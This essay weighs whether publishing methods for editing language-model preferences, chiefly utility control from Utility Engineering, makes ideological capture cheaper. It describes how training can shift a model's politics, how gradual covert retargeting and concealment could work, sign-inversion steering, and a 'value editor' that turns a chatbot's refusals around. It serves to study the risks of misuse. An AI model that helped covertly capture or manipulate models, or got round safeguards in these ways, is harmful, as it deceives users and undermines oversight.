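# Does Publishing Methods for Editing AI Preferences Make Ideological Capture Cheaper?

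## What preference editing is and what the dispute is about

Preference editing is any method that changes which outcomes a language model favours. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. When a model is repeatedly asked to choose between two outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and a new national carbon tax, it picks one more often than the other. Researchers in this area use "preferences" to mean the pattern of such choices over hundreds of outcomes, a usage that doesn't assume the model wants anything.

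In February 2025, a team from the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, and two universities published a method for editing an AI model's preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of existing models, then used a retraining method they call *utility control* to make one model match a chosen *target*, meaning the person, group or body whose preferences the model is to take on. To reduce political bias, they chose a simulated cross-section of the American public as the target, but the procedure would work just as well with a ruling party or a company's owner. This raises the question of whether publishing such methods makes it cheaper for governments and companies to install an ideology in AI systems that millions of people use.

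The disagreement is more about what would have happened without the paper than about what the method does. A publication's *marginal cost* is the change it makes in the resources needed for capture. Those who worry about publication think this change is real, because a written recipe with code saves an imitator time and failed attempts. Their critics think ordinary retraining was already enough for capture, so any serious government or company would have had the knowledge anyway (*counterfactual possession*). Others grant that such papers spread knowledge but think most of it is *defensive knowledge*, which helps people detect, prevent or reverse capture. A compromise, *selective publication*, would release some parts of the research and withhold, delay or restrict the rest.

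### The basic vocabulary

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training of an already trained model on examples of the desired answers. A bank that doesn't want its assistant to give tax advice can collect a few thousand customer questions about tax, write a polite refusal to each, and train the model on these examples until it refuses such questions without being instructed to.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. If raters keep marking down long-winded replies about how to boil an egg, the chatbot becomes brief, even though nobody wrote an example reply for it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer, related method, does not use a separate rating model. It trains the chatbot to make the better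 answer of each pair more likely, and the worse one less likely, than the starting model would have made them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes using DPO to make a small model ignore instructions that someone has planted in the text of an online deliberation.

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal signals while it runs, but not its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. For example, an engineer records the signals while the model processes enthusiastic restaurant reviews and again while it processes scathing ones, then subtracts the second set from the first. Adding this difference to the signals while the model runs makes the reviews it writes warmer. The effect ends when the engineer stops adding it.

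Retraining and steering both require access to the inside of a model. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, such as one in Meta's Llama series, and retrain them. The parameters of a closed model stay on the company's servers, and outsiders can change only what the company allows.

Preference editing is *dual-use*, meaning that it can serve harmful ends as well as good ones, just as a study of how locks fail helps both locksmiths and burglars. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues concede this in the later version of *Utility Engineering*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They write that the techniques "could potentially be misused to instill harmful values" but judge the benefits to be greater. On the conference's checklist, they also wrote that they anticipate no risks from releasing their data or models. Both statements can be true, because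 a list of outcomes and a small retrained model are fairly harmless to release, and the dispute is about the technique rather than these materials.

*Ideological capture* is the deliberate shaping of a widely used model to serve the political views or interests of those who control it, against the interests of its users. A clear case would be an education ministry quietly retraining the tutoring assistant in every state school so that its history answers flatter the governing party. An unplanned political lean doesn't count, even if it is strong. For example, Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their choices among 150 US policy proposals and found that most had similar preferences, which they suspect comes from shared training data. A party's openly partisan chatbot doesn't count either, because its users are getting what they wanted.

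### How utility control works

The method begins by measuring a model's preferences. The researchers show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask it to reply with the letter of the one it prefers. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. Since models sometimes favour a letter regardless of the outcome it labels, the researchers ask each question ten times in each order and record the share of replies that goes to each outcome. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, which averages out to indifference. This reading seems fair, because the model consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

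The shares then go into a Thurstonian utility model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome gets a mean utility μ, its place on a scale of desirability, and a variance σ², which stands for how much that place wobbles from one reply to the next. The predicted probability that the language model picks x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

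where Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. Suppose x sits one unit above y and both variances are 1. The fraction is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ gives 76%. Halve both standard deviations and the same gap gives 92%.

A fitting program searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the observed shares. If a model's picks went in circles (x over y, y over z, z over x), no values would fit them well, so the researchers use the quality of the fit to test coherence. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, and the fit improved with the models' general ability. In the conference version by Mazeika and colleagues, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the GPT-4o choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random.

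A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who deliberate on a public question. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one to set the target preferences. For each question, they drew six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They assigned each profile a party, Democrat or Republican with equal chance. A larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then played each of the six and voted for A or B. Because it answered for each profile separately, with no deliberation, the result resembles a very small opinion poll more than an assembly.

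The poll's wording also matters. In their prompt, the researchers tell the model not to assume "far left ideologies" when it plays a Democrat and not to assume "moderate ideologies" when it plays a Republican. They give no reason for this asymmetry, though they may have wanted to offset the voting model's own lean. Whatever the reason, whoever writes the prompt can shift the target with a single sentence.

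Training uses the vote shares directly. Write p for the share of the six votes that went to outcome A, and P(A) and P(B) for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two letters. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

$$-\,p \log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

If five of the six profiles choose A, p is 0.83. A model that gives each letter 50% then has a loss of 0.69. One that gives A 83% has a loss of 0.45, the lowest possible. One that gives A 99% has a loss of 0.78, which is worse than the 50% model's. Training therefore teaches the model to match the split among the profiles as well as to favour the majority's choice, though six profiles allow only seven possible splits.

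A second term protects the rest of the model's behaviour. Alongside the preference questions, the model processes ordinary instructions and answers from a public collection called Magpie-Pro-300k, and the loss grows with the squared distance between its internal signals and those of the unedited original on the same text:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert h^{l}_{\theta}(x) - h^{l}_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

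Here x is a piece of the ordinary text, h is the set of signals at layer l, θ is the parameters being trained, and θ₀ is the original parameters. This term does not penalize an edit that changes the answers to preference questions but leaves the handling of recipes and computer code unchanged. The researchers also froze the last part of the network, which turns internal signals into probabilities for words.

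The utility model is not part of this loss. Its μ and σ are used only to measure the language model before and after training. The training fits the votes on each question, which makes utility control a form of SFT. Mazeika and colleagues call the method preliminary and introduce it as a "simple supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline". They distinguish it from methods that modify surface behaviour by its aim, which is to reshape the underlying preferences. Its mechanism is still ordinary fine-tuning, with an unusual choice of training questions and a penalty for side effects.

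### What the experiment found

The team combined 373 outcomes into 12,746 questions, using 10,196 for training and 2,550 for testing. Their model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is open-weight and has eight billion parameters, a small number even when the paper appeared. They trained it for two *epochs*, or full passes through the training questions.

Training raised the model's agreement with the majority of the simulated assembly from 73.2% to 90.6% of the 2,550 test questions. That is a gain of about 440 questions, and it removes roughly two thirds of the original disagreement. This is a solid result for so little training, but agreement was already high beforehand, perhaps because many of the choices are easy ones on which voters of different parties would agree, and because the simulated voters and the trained model both come from the Llama family.

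The test was also fairly easy. With 373 outcomes and 10,196 training questions, each outcome appears in about 55 questions on average, so a test question nearly always pairs two outcomes that appeared many times in training in other pairings. The 90.6% figure therefore shows that the training carries over to new combinations of familiar outcomes, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of outcomes.

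Mazeika and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for wider effects. The first is the political map, on which the edited model moved away from the cluster of other models. The team describes its political bias as "visibly reduced", a judgement from a plot on which real politicians also appear only as simulations by a language model. The second is a test of *utility maximisation*, which asks the model open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and counts how often its free answer is the option with the highest fitted utility. The score was 36.6% before the edit and 30.0% after it, which the researchers read as mostly preserved. It is also a relative drop of 18%, from a level at which the model's free answers already missed its top-ranked option nearly two times in three. This may be the more important number for ideological capture, because people who use a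 chatbot usually ask for explanations, summaries and advice, and rarely ask it to pick a lettered option.

### Later work and the argument over coherence

The conference version keeps the same figures for utility control and adds a link to code and data and a list of limitations. One limitation is that the political experiments use language models as stand-ins for people, so they count as "proof-of-concept demonstrations". Another is that each outcome describes news about the world without saying what the world was like before. A model that assumes cancer is already cured may put a low value on the news that cancer has been cured, so utilities from different models are not strictly comparable.

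Other researchers have mostly worked on measuring preferences rather than editing them. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on the Thurstonian approach to study models' preferences about schooling, and Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, uses a similar method to estimate how models trade one good against another. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how probable the relevant facts are and what it would decide, then work out how bad each possible outcome would have to be for that decision to be the best one. As of October 2026 no independent replication of the retraining step appears to exist, so the rise to 90.6% rests on one team's report about one small model.

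In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) more directly challenge the claim that models have coherent utilities at all. They object that some utility function will fit almost any fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether preferences hold up when the options change in a sensible way. They took outcomes from the original list and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from weak to strong in whatever makes the outcome attractive. After an audit, they kept 100 of these seven-version sets and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per alternative. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing an outcome should never fall as the outcome improves. The scores below give the share of choice-rate curves that passed this test for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the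 answer.

| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Under this measure, a single dip from 50% to 48% fails a whole curve, although a perfectly flat curve passes. A score of 41.3% therefore means that more than half the curves contain at least one reversal, not that the choices are noise. The middle-sized model also scored higher than the largest, which fits poorly with the earlier finding that coherence grows with scale, though three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. Developers may also be able to add coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics paper that reviews this literature, treats departures from rational choice as open to intervention.

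It is also unclear whether a model's stated preferences guide its other behavior. *Do LLMs have desires* describes an experiment that repeats the paired-choice measurement on recent models, then tests whether the preferred outcomes work as incentives. The test uses writing tasks on which models are known to do better when told to try harder. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a paper on the same question, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, whose title gives a negative answer.

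The training step fits votes, so it would raise agreement with the target even in a model without coherent utilities. But if a model's choices are only loosely consistent, ten thousand corrected answers are weaker evidence of how it will behave in a new kind of situation. That is as much a problem for a government that hopes to install an ideology this way as for an auditor who hopes to find one from the model's multiple-choice answers.

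### What one run costs

Mazeika and colleagues used Nvidia A100 chips but don't report the running cost, which can be estimated from their sample sizes. The totals below are calculated from the published numbers and assumed text lengths, and none appears in the paper. Six votes on each of 12,746 questions make 76,476 simulated votes. Two epochs over 10,196 questions make 20,392 training passes.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. Assuming 100 tokens per question, the training passes cover about two million tokens, so a model with eight billion parameters needs roughly 10¹⁷ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of an A100's rated peak, would finish in about a quarter of an hour.

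The other parts of the procedure probably take more computing time than this. Reading a text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 76,476 votes from a 70-billion-parameter model, at an assumed 200 tokens each, need about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or six hours on the same chip. The term that preserves other behaviour is harder to estimate because the researchers don't say how much ordinary text they used. One full pass through 300,000 examples of 500 tokens would take about 10¹⁹ operations, or a little over a day. Even on that generous assumption, the whole run needs less than a day and a half on one chip, which costs about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

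Memory is a harder constraint to meet than speed. Standard training of every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for this model, and the largest A100 holds 80. An imitator would need at least two chips or a method that uses less memory, and such a method is public and well documented. The experiment in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* retrained a compressed version of the same Llama model with free software libraries and LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

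### Six components of the cost of capture

Capturing a widely used model takes more than a hundred dollars. It requires at least authority over the model, computing, data, and expertise, and whoever does it must also accept some loss of quality and conceal the change. Publishing a method affects some of these requirements but not others.

*Authority* is the power to change a model and deploy the changed version to its users. A company has it over its own products. A government may get it through ownership, law, procurement or threats. Anyone else can retrain an open-weight model, but retraining it doesn't give them users. A paper on training methods cannot make authority easier to get, and for most would-be captors it is probably the hardest of the six to get.

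There is little left to save on *computing*. The estimate above scales with the number of parameters, so the training passes for the largest Llama in the study, which has 405 billion, would need about fifty times as many operations as those for the small one. That would still cost a trivial amount compared with building such a model. A more efficient method of preference editing would therefore cut an expense already too small for any government or large company to notice.

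*Data* here means examples of what the target wants. A ministry that uses ordinary SFT has to write the approved answers or pay people to write them. Utility control shows how to avoid that work by having a language model play the target. The same paper simulates more than thirty political figures and party averages by telling a model who it is, and the correlations between their simulated preferences are plausible: 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. Replacing the assembly with a party leader would take only a change of prompt. The paper therefore does make data cheaper, although the idea of polling simulated people was already in the literature, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. A simulation may also get its subject wrong. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave pairs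 of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and found that the model's choices carry information about what people choose. Whether the same holds for the preferences of a particular politburo is unknown.

A paper can also reduce the expertise needed to make a training run succeed. The published description gives the loss, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the dataset sizes and the advice to freeze the output layer, and the code supplies most of the rest. An engineer who has fine-tuned a model before would recognise every ingredient and would need perhaps a few days to assemble something similar without the paper. A small political organisation with one enthusiastic programmer would gain more, although it would still lack authority over any model people use.

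Heavy-handed editing tends to damage a model, and users leave a bad product if they can, so any estimate of how hard capture is should include *lost quality*. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes this trade-off for activation steering and related interventions. It separates a model's inclination towards a concept from its competence at the task, which it confusingly calls "utility", and treats the chance of a successful on-message answer as the product of the two. When steering raises inclination but reduces competence, a positive restaurant review degenerates into a string of repeated food words. A published method could help a captor avoid this damage. The penalty on changed internal signals is meant to keep the rest of the model intact, and Mazeika and colleagues say that it preserved performance in their experiments, though they give no test scores to support this.

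*Concealment* is the effort of keeping the change from users, staff, journalists and regulators, and publication both reduces and increases it. An edit that shifts thousands of small choices is harder to notice than a list of banned topics or a slogan in every answer. A captor could also borrow the method's respectable vocabulary and announce that the model now reflects a citizens' assembly, without publishing the prompt that defined the citizens. But the measuring half of the method can reveal preferences that contradict a model's answers to direct questions. Under the default in the conference version, measuring preferences over 500 outcomes takes about 9,000 paired questions, each asked twenty times. An outsider can collect these roughly 180,000 one-letter answers without access to the parameters, provided that the operator doesn't cut off the account.

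## The case that publication makes ideological capture cheaper

The worry that governments and companies will use AI to shape what people believe predates today's chatbots. *Ideological engineering and social control* (Miller, 2017) presented it as a neglected topic in AI safety research. More recently, some researchers have argued that their own field's methods for making a model behave well also work for people who want it to behave badly, so better methods give censors better tools.

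### Methods that serve any purpose

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this argument in detail in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper that appeared at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The paper concerns *alignment*, the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic" because this definition doesn't specify whose intentions and values count. The training that makes a model withhold bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold the facts of a massacre.

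They divide the danger into censorship, which keeps information from users, and manipulation, which influences users, often without their knowledge. For example, a government's history tutor could censor a famine by refusing to discuss it, or manipulate students by blaming it on the weather. Preference editing lends itself more to manipulation, because it changes which outcomes a model favours rather than which subjects it will discuss.

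All alignment suppresses or changes some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision.

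The condition about powerful actors is close to the definition of ideological capture, but it also covers non-ideological cases, such as a company secretly training its assistant to recommend the company's own insurance. The human-rights condition covers a popular government that openly removes its critics from a national chatbot's answers. Ball and Hackemann accept that harder cases, such as the line between free speech and hate speech, depend partly on the society that judges them. Both conditions apply to what someone does with a model, so publishing a method meets neither. A case against publication therefore also needs a premise about how papers lead to misuse.

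Ball and Hackemann supply part of that premise by comparing older methods with newer ones. To change the values that a model learns through RLHF, a company has to choose suitable raters, collect their judgements and retrain the model that predicts them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment train a model on written principles or policies, so a company can start changing the model's values by editing a document. Classifiers, the separate programs that check a chatbot's input or output and block forbidden material, have also improved. A keyword filter that blocks a banned politician's name also blocks text about other people with that name, while a more accurate classifier lets that text through and catches criticism that never names the politician.

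The argument is perhaps strongest for research on robustness, which tries to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Ball and Hackemann raise this while describing the view, more radical than their own, that alignment research should stop. On that view, jailbreaks are a "freedom insurance" for people under repressive governments, much like the private networks that get around internet censorship. The difficulty remains even if alignment research should continue, because safety researchers and censors both want a model that users can't talk out of its training.

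Ball and Hackemann do not ask for alignment research to stop. They cite reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty alignment, the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage that more autonomous systems could do. They propose transparency, independent auditing, competition between models, public education and more honest reflection by researchers on misuse. None of these would prevent researchers from publishing a method. Someone who wants to restrict publication can cite Ball and Hackemann for the claim that better methods help censors, but not for the conclusion that researchers should withhold those methods.

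### The alignment paradox

Ball and Hackemann worry mainly about the people who control a model, while West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, worry about adversaries who want to reverse the values of somebody else's model. West and Aydin claim that the better developers align a model with one set of values, the easier it may become to realign it with opposing ones. They apply this to values of any kind and don't say which side is right.

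They argue that a model can't learn what good behaviour is without learning what bad behaviour is. Alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model represents. An adversary may then be able to switch the model from good behaviour to bad, which they call "sign-inversion", without changing its grammar, knowledge or manners.

West and Aydin illustrate this with activation steering. Take questions about Vladimir Putin that a model could answer favourably, neutrally or critically. Just before it answers question x, the model's internal signals form a long list of numbers, v(x). West and Aydin suppose that the signals before a favourable answer differ from those before a neutral one by roughly the same amount, c, whatever the question:

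$$v^{+}(x) \approx v(x) + c$$

An adversary can add c to get favourable answers or subtract it to get critical ones. They suggest that in a strongly aligned model, the signals for favourable answers form a tight cluster far from the rest, so adding c makes nearly every answer favourable. In a weakly aligned model, the clusters overlap, so adding c leaves many answers unchanged. However, the clusters in their article are an illustration, not measurements from a model.

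Another of their examples needs no access to the model's internals. An adversary could train a second model, a "value editor", to rewrite a chatbot's answers, using training data from the chatbot itself. ChatGPT refuses to rewrite a neutral sentence so that it justifies the invasion of Ukraine, but it will turn a justifying sentence into a neutral one. The adversary collects many such pairs and reverses them, so that the editor learns to turn neutral sentences into justifying ones. An autocratic state could then run a website that forwards questions to a foreign chatbot and edits the replies. This would remove much of the difficulty of getting authority over a model, since the state would only need authority over the website.

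The paradox also applies to captured models, though West and Aydin don't discuss this. By their reasoning, a model trained to separate the party line sharply from dissent should be easy to push towards dissent. If they are right, capture is easier to carry out but also easier to undo, at least for people with the necessary access.

### Experiments that bear on the paradox

West and Aydin published the article, an opinion piece, in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in March 2025. They end it by asking other researchers to formalise and investigate the paradox. As of October 2026, no direct reply or test appears to exist, but several experiments are relevant to parts of it.

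The closest study is *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which is about fine-tuning. In its experiments, models that had been more deeply aligned returned faster to their earlier behaviour when trained in the opposite direction. According to a summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models that had seen more examples of good behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster when trained on bad examples, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The proposed explanation is that the text from a model's original training vastly outweighs the alignment data, so the model returns towards what it learned first.

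This supports half of the paradox, since more aligned models did lose their alignment faster. But they returned to the behaviour of their original training rather than adopting an opposing set of values. A captor who wants a model to favour one party's programme usually has to push it away from that original behaviour, and should expect the same tendency to revert to weaken the new values. These results are therefore at least as discouraging as they are helpful for ideological capture.

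Work on steering gives some support to the picture of separate clusters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) covers 36 datasets, each contrasting a behaviour with its opposite, and measures d′, the gap between the centres of the two clusters relative to their scatter. Steering worked better and pushed fewer answers the wrong way where d′ was higher. However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no correlation between the size of the separation and the success of steering. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2025 study looked at raw distance, and clusters that are far apart can still overlap if they are wide enough. Neither result settles whether the paradox holds, because both studies compare one behaviour with another, and testing the paradox requires comparing more and less aligned versions of the same model.

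The assumption of a single offset for every question looks weaker. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) derived 36 steering vectors, the offsets that West and Aydin write as c, from prompts designed to bring out a particular style. The vectors had significantly less effect on summarising text and writing emails. This matters to a captor because people mostly use chatbots for such tasks.

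Reversing the sign of a vector used to reduce harmful behaviour works in at least one case. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) built a vector from the difference between a harmfully trained model and its original. Subtracting the vector reduced harmful behaviour, and adding it raised the harm score from 70.7 to 79.2. The model was already behaving badly, so this is weak evidence about whether a well-aligned one would be easier to make harmful.

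There is also good evidence that aligned models can recognise bad behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions about AI conduct. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. But a model that can recognise bad behaviour isn't necessarily easy to misalign, and the experiment didn't test how hard that would be. The paradox remains a plausible conjecture, and its central comparison hasn't been tested for political values.

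### What utility control would offer a captor

West and Aydin wrote before utility control existed, and Ball and Hackemann's survey focuses on more common methods, but their arguments apply fairly directly to utility control.

First, publication gives a captor a way to measure whether its training worked. Without one, a ministry that retrains a chatbot on approved answers must read a great many replies to find out. With utility control, its engineers could track how often the model agrees with the target on unseen questions, try different settings and keep the best. Mazeika and colleagues reached 90.6% agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly, but they could have used a politburo as the target instead. They also measured GPT-4o's preferences in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and found that the results correlated strongly. If that holds for edited models, a government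 could use one score for a service in several languages. However, a team that trains hard for the score may end up with a model that does well on the test questions but talks much as it did before.

Graded targets would give a captor control over how far to go. Training uses p, the probability that the target prefers outcome A to outcome B, so an engineer can ask for a slight preference as easily as for a strong one. An engineer could even mix the party's preferences with the model's own:

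$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{party}}$$

Suppose the model now chooses a carbon tax over some alternative 60% of the time, and the party would choose it 10% of the time. With λ at 0.2, the new target is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. This moves the model from mild support to indifference, and λ can rise again next quarter. Mazeika and colleagues do not propose this, but their loss function would work with these numbers unchanged. A yes-or-no label on each question would make such a gradual shift harder to specify.

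Their claims about generalisation matter even more to how much work a captor must do. Mazeika and colleagues write in their introduction that the edit "generalizes robustly to scenarios beyond the training distribution", and they cite the reduced political bias as evidence. If training on thousands of short questions about kayaks, poverty and interest rates shifts a model's politics broadly, then a captor needs no political essays, approved history answers or list of sensitive topics. The evidence is thin, resting on a plot and on new pairings of familiar outcomes, but a reader who accepts the introduction's claim would conclude that broad political change takes little work.

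Critics have probably worried most about how easily the target can change. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as rewriting a model's preferences to match "a specified target entity", with the citizens' assembly as an example. That entity appears in the loss function only as p, so the training code works the same way whether p comes from a census sample, a party congress or one person. The more than 30 politicians and party averages they simulated could also supply p, from prompts as short as "You are Joe Biden" followed by the usual question.

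Mazeika and colleagues used these simulations only to compare models with politicians, and did not train a model on any of them. That someone could do so is an inference from combining the two parts of the paper. An engineer would need only to collect a simulated leader's choices on a sample of pairs, fit the Thurstonian utility model, and use the same formula to calculate p for any other pair. For 373 outcomes, that covers all 69,378 possible pairs. The results would inherit the simulator's errors, and because its knowledge cutoff was December 2023, they would miss any later change in a leader's views. A party with a written programme could correct this by putting the programme in the prompt.

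The Center for AI Safety led the research, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* presents the result as a sign that people can actively steer AI preferences. The newsletter also calls the question of whose values to encode "a critical open problem". Critics mainly object that the method works before anyone has answered that question. But the same objection applies to RLHF with hand-picked raters and to any training method that learns from examples. Utility control differs only in how little effort it takes to change the target, and even then, a company that trains its models on written principles can do something similar by rewriting the principles.

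Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict a model's preferences from its internal signals, and did so more accurately in larger models. This suggests a direction in which an adversary might push those signals to change the preferences. But reversing all of a model's preferences would produce a model that favours asteroid strikes and rising poverty, which is no use to any political party. An adversary would need to isolate the political preferences and reverse only those, which Mazeika and colleagues did not attempt.

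### From possible misuse to cheaper misuse

All of this shows that a captor could use utility control, but not that publishing it made capture cheaper. That would require some captor to learn of the method from the paper or later work based on it, use it, and spend less than the next-best method would have cost. Ball and Hackemann document governments and companies shaping models for political ends, but not what any of them would have spent without a particular publication.

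The known uses of the paper involve measuring AI preferences rather than editing them. xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, cited it in a draft risk framework that same month. The draft proposed measuring whether future models value power or resist changes to their values, with example thresholds such as a correlation below zero between a model's preferences and coercive power. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the final version instead based its criterion for misalignment on a test of honesty, with a plan to add others. Arctotherium, an independent writer, drew on the paper to study how models treat people of different political affiliations. When Grok's politics did change, the cause was apparently a new system prompt (hidden instructions placed before each conversation), according to Ball and Hackemann, so xAI seems to have used a much simpler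 method even though it certainly knew of the paper.

Two cases prove little. Anyone attempting ideological capture has good reason to hide their methods, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, though the incentive for secrecy doesn't show that there is one.

Ball and Hackemann could also answer that examining a single paper misses their claim, which is about a whole field that keeps improving its methods. Small savings can add up. If each of a hundred papers cut the cost of capture by 2%, nobody would notice the effect of any one, but together they would leave about 13% of the original cost (0.98¹⁰⁰). This seems to be the best version of the case, and it fits the history reasonably well. Without public research on RLHF and its successors, a government that wanted a reliably loyal chatbot would have had to invent much of the technology itself.

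The savings add up only if each paper saves a captor something the others don't. If ten papers describe ten ways of doing the same job, a captor needs only one of them. Utility control is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so much of what it offers a captor was probably already in print. Its most likely separate contributions are the score and the cheap simulated target. Even if the savings do add up, withholding one paper would deny a captor only that paper's 2%, and the field would lose whatever the paper contributed to safety. The cumulative argument is therefore a stronger case for changing how the whole field works than for withholding any particular paper.

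Researchers could measure the effect of a single paper fairly directly. They could give two groups of engineers the same open-weight model and the same political target, harmless or invented. One group would have *Utility Engineering* and its code, and the other would have only the fine-tuning literature from before February 2025. The researchers would then compare hours worked, failed runs, the quality of the finished models and how far each model's politics had moved in ordinary conversation. No such trial appears to exist, but a large gap between the groups would be the first real evidence that publication lowers the cost of capture. A negligible gap would suggest that the paper saves engineers of that skill almost nothing.

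## The case that publication adds little because fine-tuning already suffices

Sceptics about the danger of publication would expect a trial like that to find a negligible gap. Their argument has three premises:

1. The actors with the most power to capture a widely used model, namely AI companies and the governments that can give them orders, already have SFT and RLHF.
2. SFT and RLHF are enough for capture.
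3. An actor that already has enough gains little from one more method.

If all three premises are true, one more paper on preference editing changes little, at least for these actors. The first is hard to dispute, since every company with a modern chatbot uses SFT and nearly all use RLHF or something close to it. The second is an empirical claim, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about it.

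The third premise is weaker than it looks, because ordinary fine-tuning could be sufficient for ideological capture and still be expensive or imprecise. The argument works only if fine-tuning is already so cheap and precise that a new method would have little left to improve.

### The experiments of 2024

Researchers were changing chatbots' political leanings well before utility control appeared. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found that most scored left of centre. He then retrained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service.

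He trained RightWingGPT on 31,848 snippets, or 6.8 million tokens. The text came from magazines such as *National Review*, books by conservative writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 itself had written. He trained LeftWingGPT on a similar amount of left-leaning text. After two passes through the data, each model had moved to its intended side on the tests. At an assumed price of $8 per million tokens, training RightWingGPT would have cost about $110.

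Rozado also made a third model, DepolarizingGPT, to combine left-leaning and right-leaning perspectives in its answers, and it scored closer to the centre. Mazeika and colleagues wanted roughly the same thing from their simulated citizens' assembly a year later. On these tests, though, a model has to pick from a list of answers, so the results are little evidence of how it would explain a tax reform to someone who asked.

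Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, did something similar with open-weight models and a single Nvidia A40 chip. They took posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. They used Llama3-70B, a larger open-weight model, to discard irrelevant posts and write a question that each remaining post could answer. This gave them 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. For DPO, they also used the model to generate pairs of opposing answers, 2,800 for the right-leaning version and 2,300 for the left-leaning one.

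Agiza and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on these datasets and had GPT-4 score the replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Llama3-8B's scores approached 20 after training on right-leaning data. The prompts were few and blunt, such as a request for the model's opinion of Donald Trump, so the scores measure open partisanship rather than the subtler kind that someone attempting ideological capture would probably prefer.

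*PoliTune* also shows that some know-how matters. Training on raw posts without the generated questions shifted the model inefficiently. Even with the questions, the results could be poor. When asked about its ideology, a Mistral model trained on the left-leaning posts called itself a libertarian and ended with the stray words "can't afford it". The synthetic answer pairs gave more coherent results. An engineer who had never seen such work might waste a week on raw posts, but by the end of 2024 the better method was public, along with its code and data.

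### Refusals and finer positions

Many chatbots avoid taking sides on political questions, and anyone trying to capture one ideologically would first have to remove that reluctance. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, measured how easily training removes it. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open-weight model. Each version then responded to 105 statements on topics such as taxes, abortion and guns, and another model classified each response as agreeing, disagreeing or declining to take a side.

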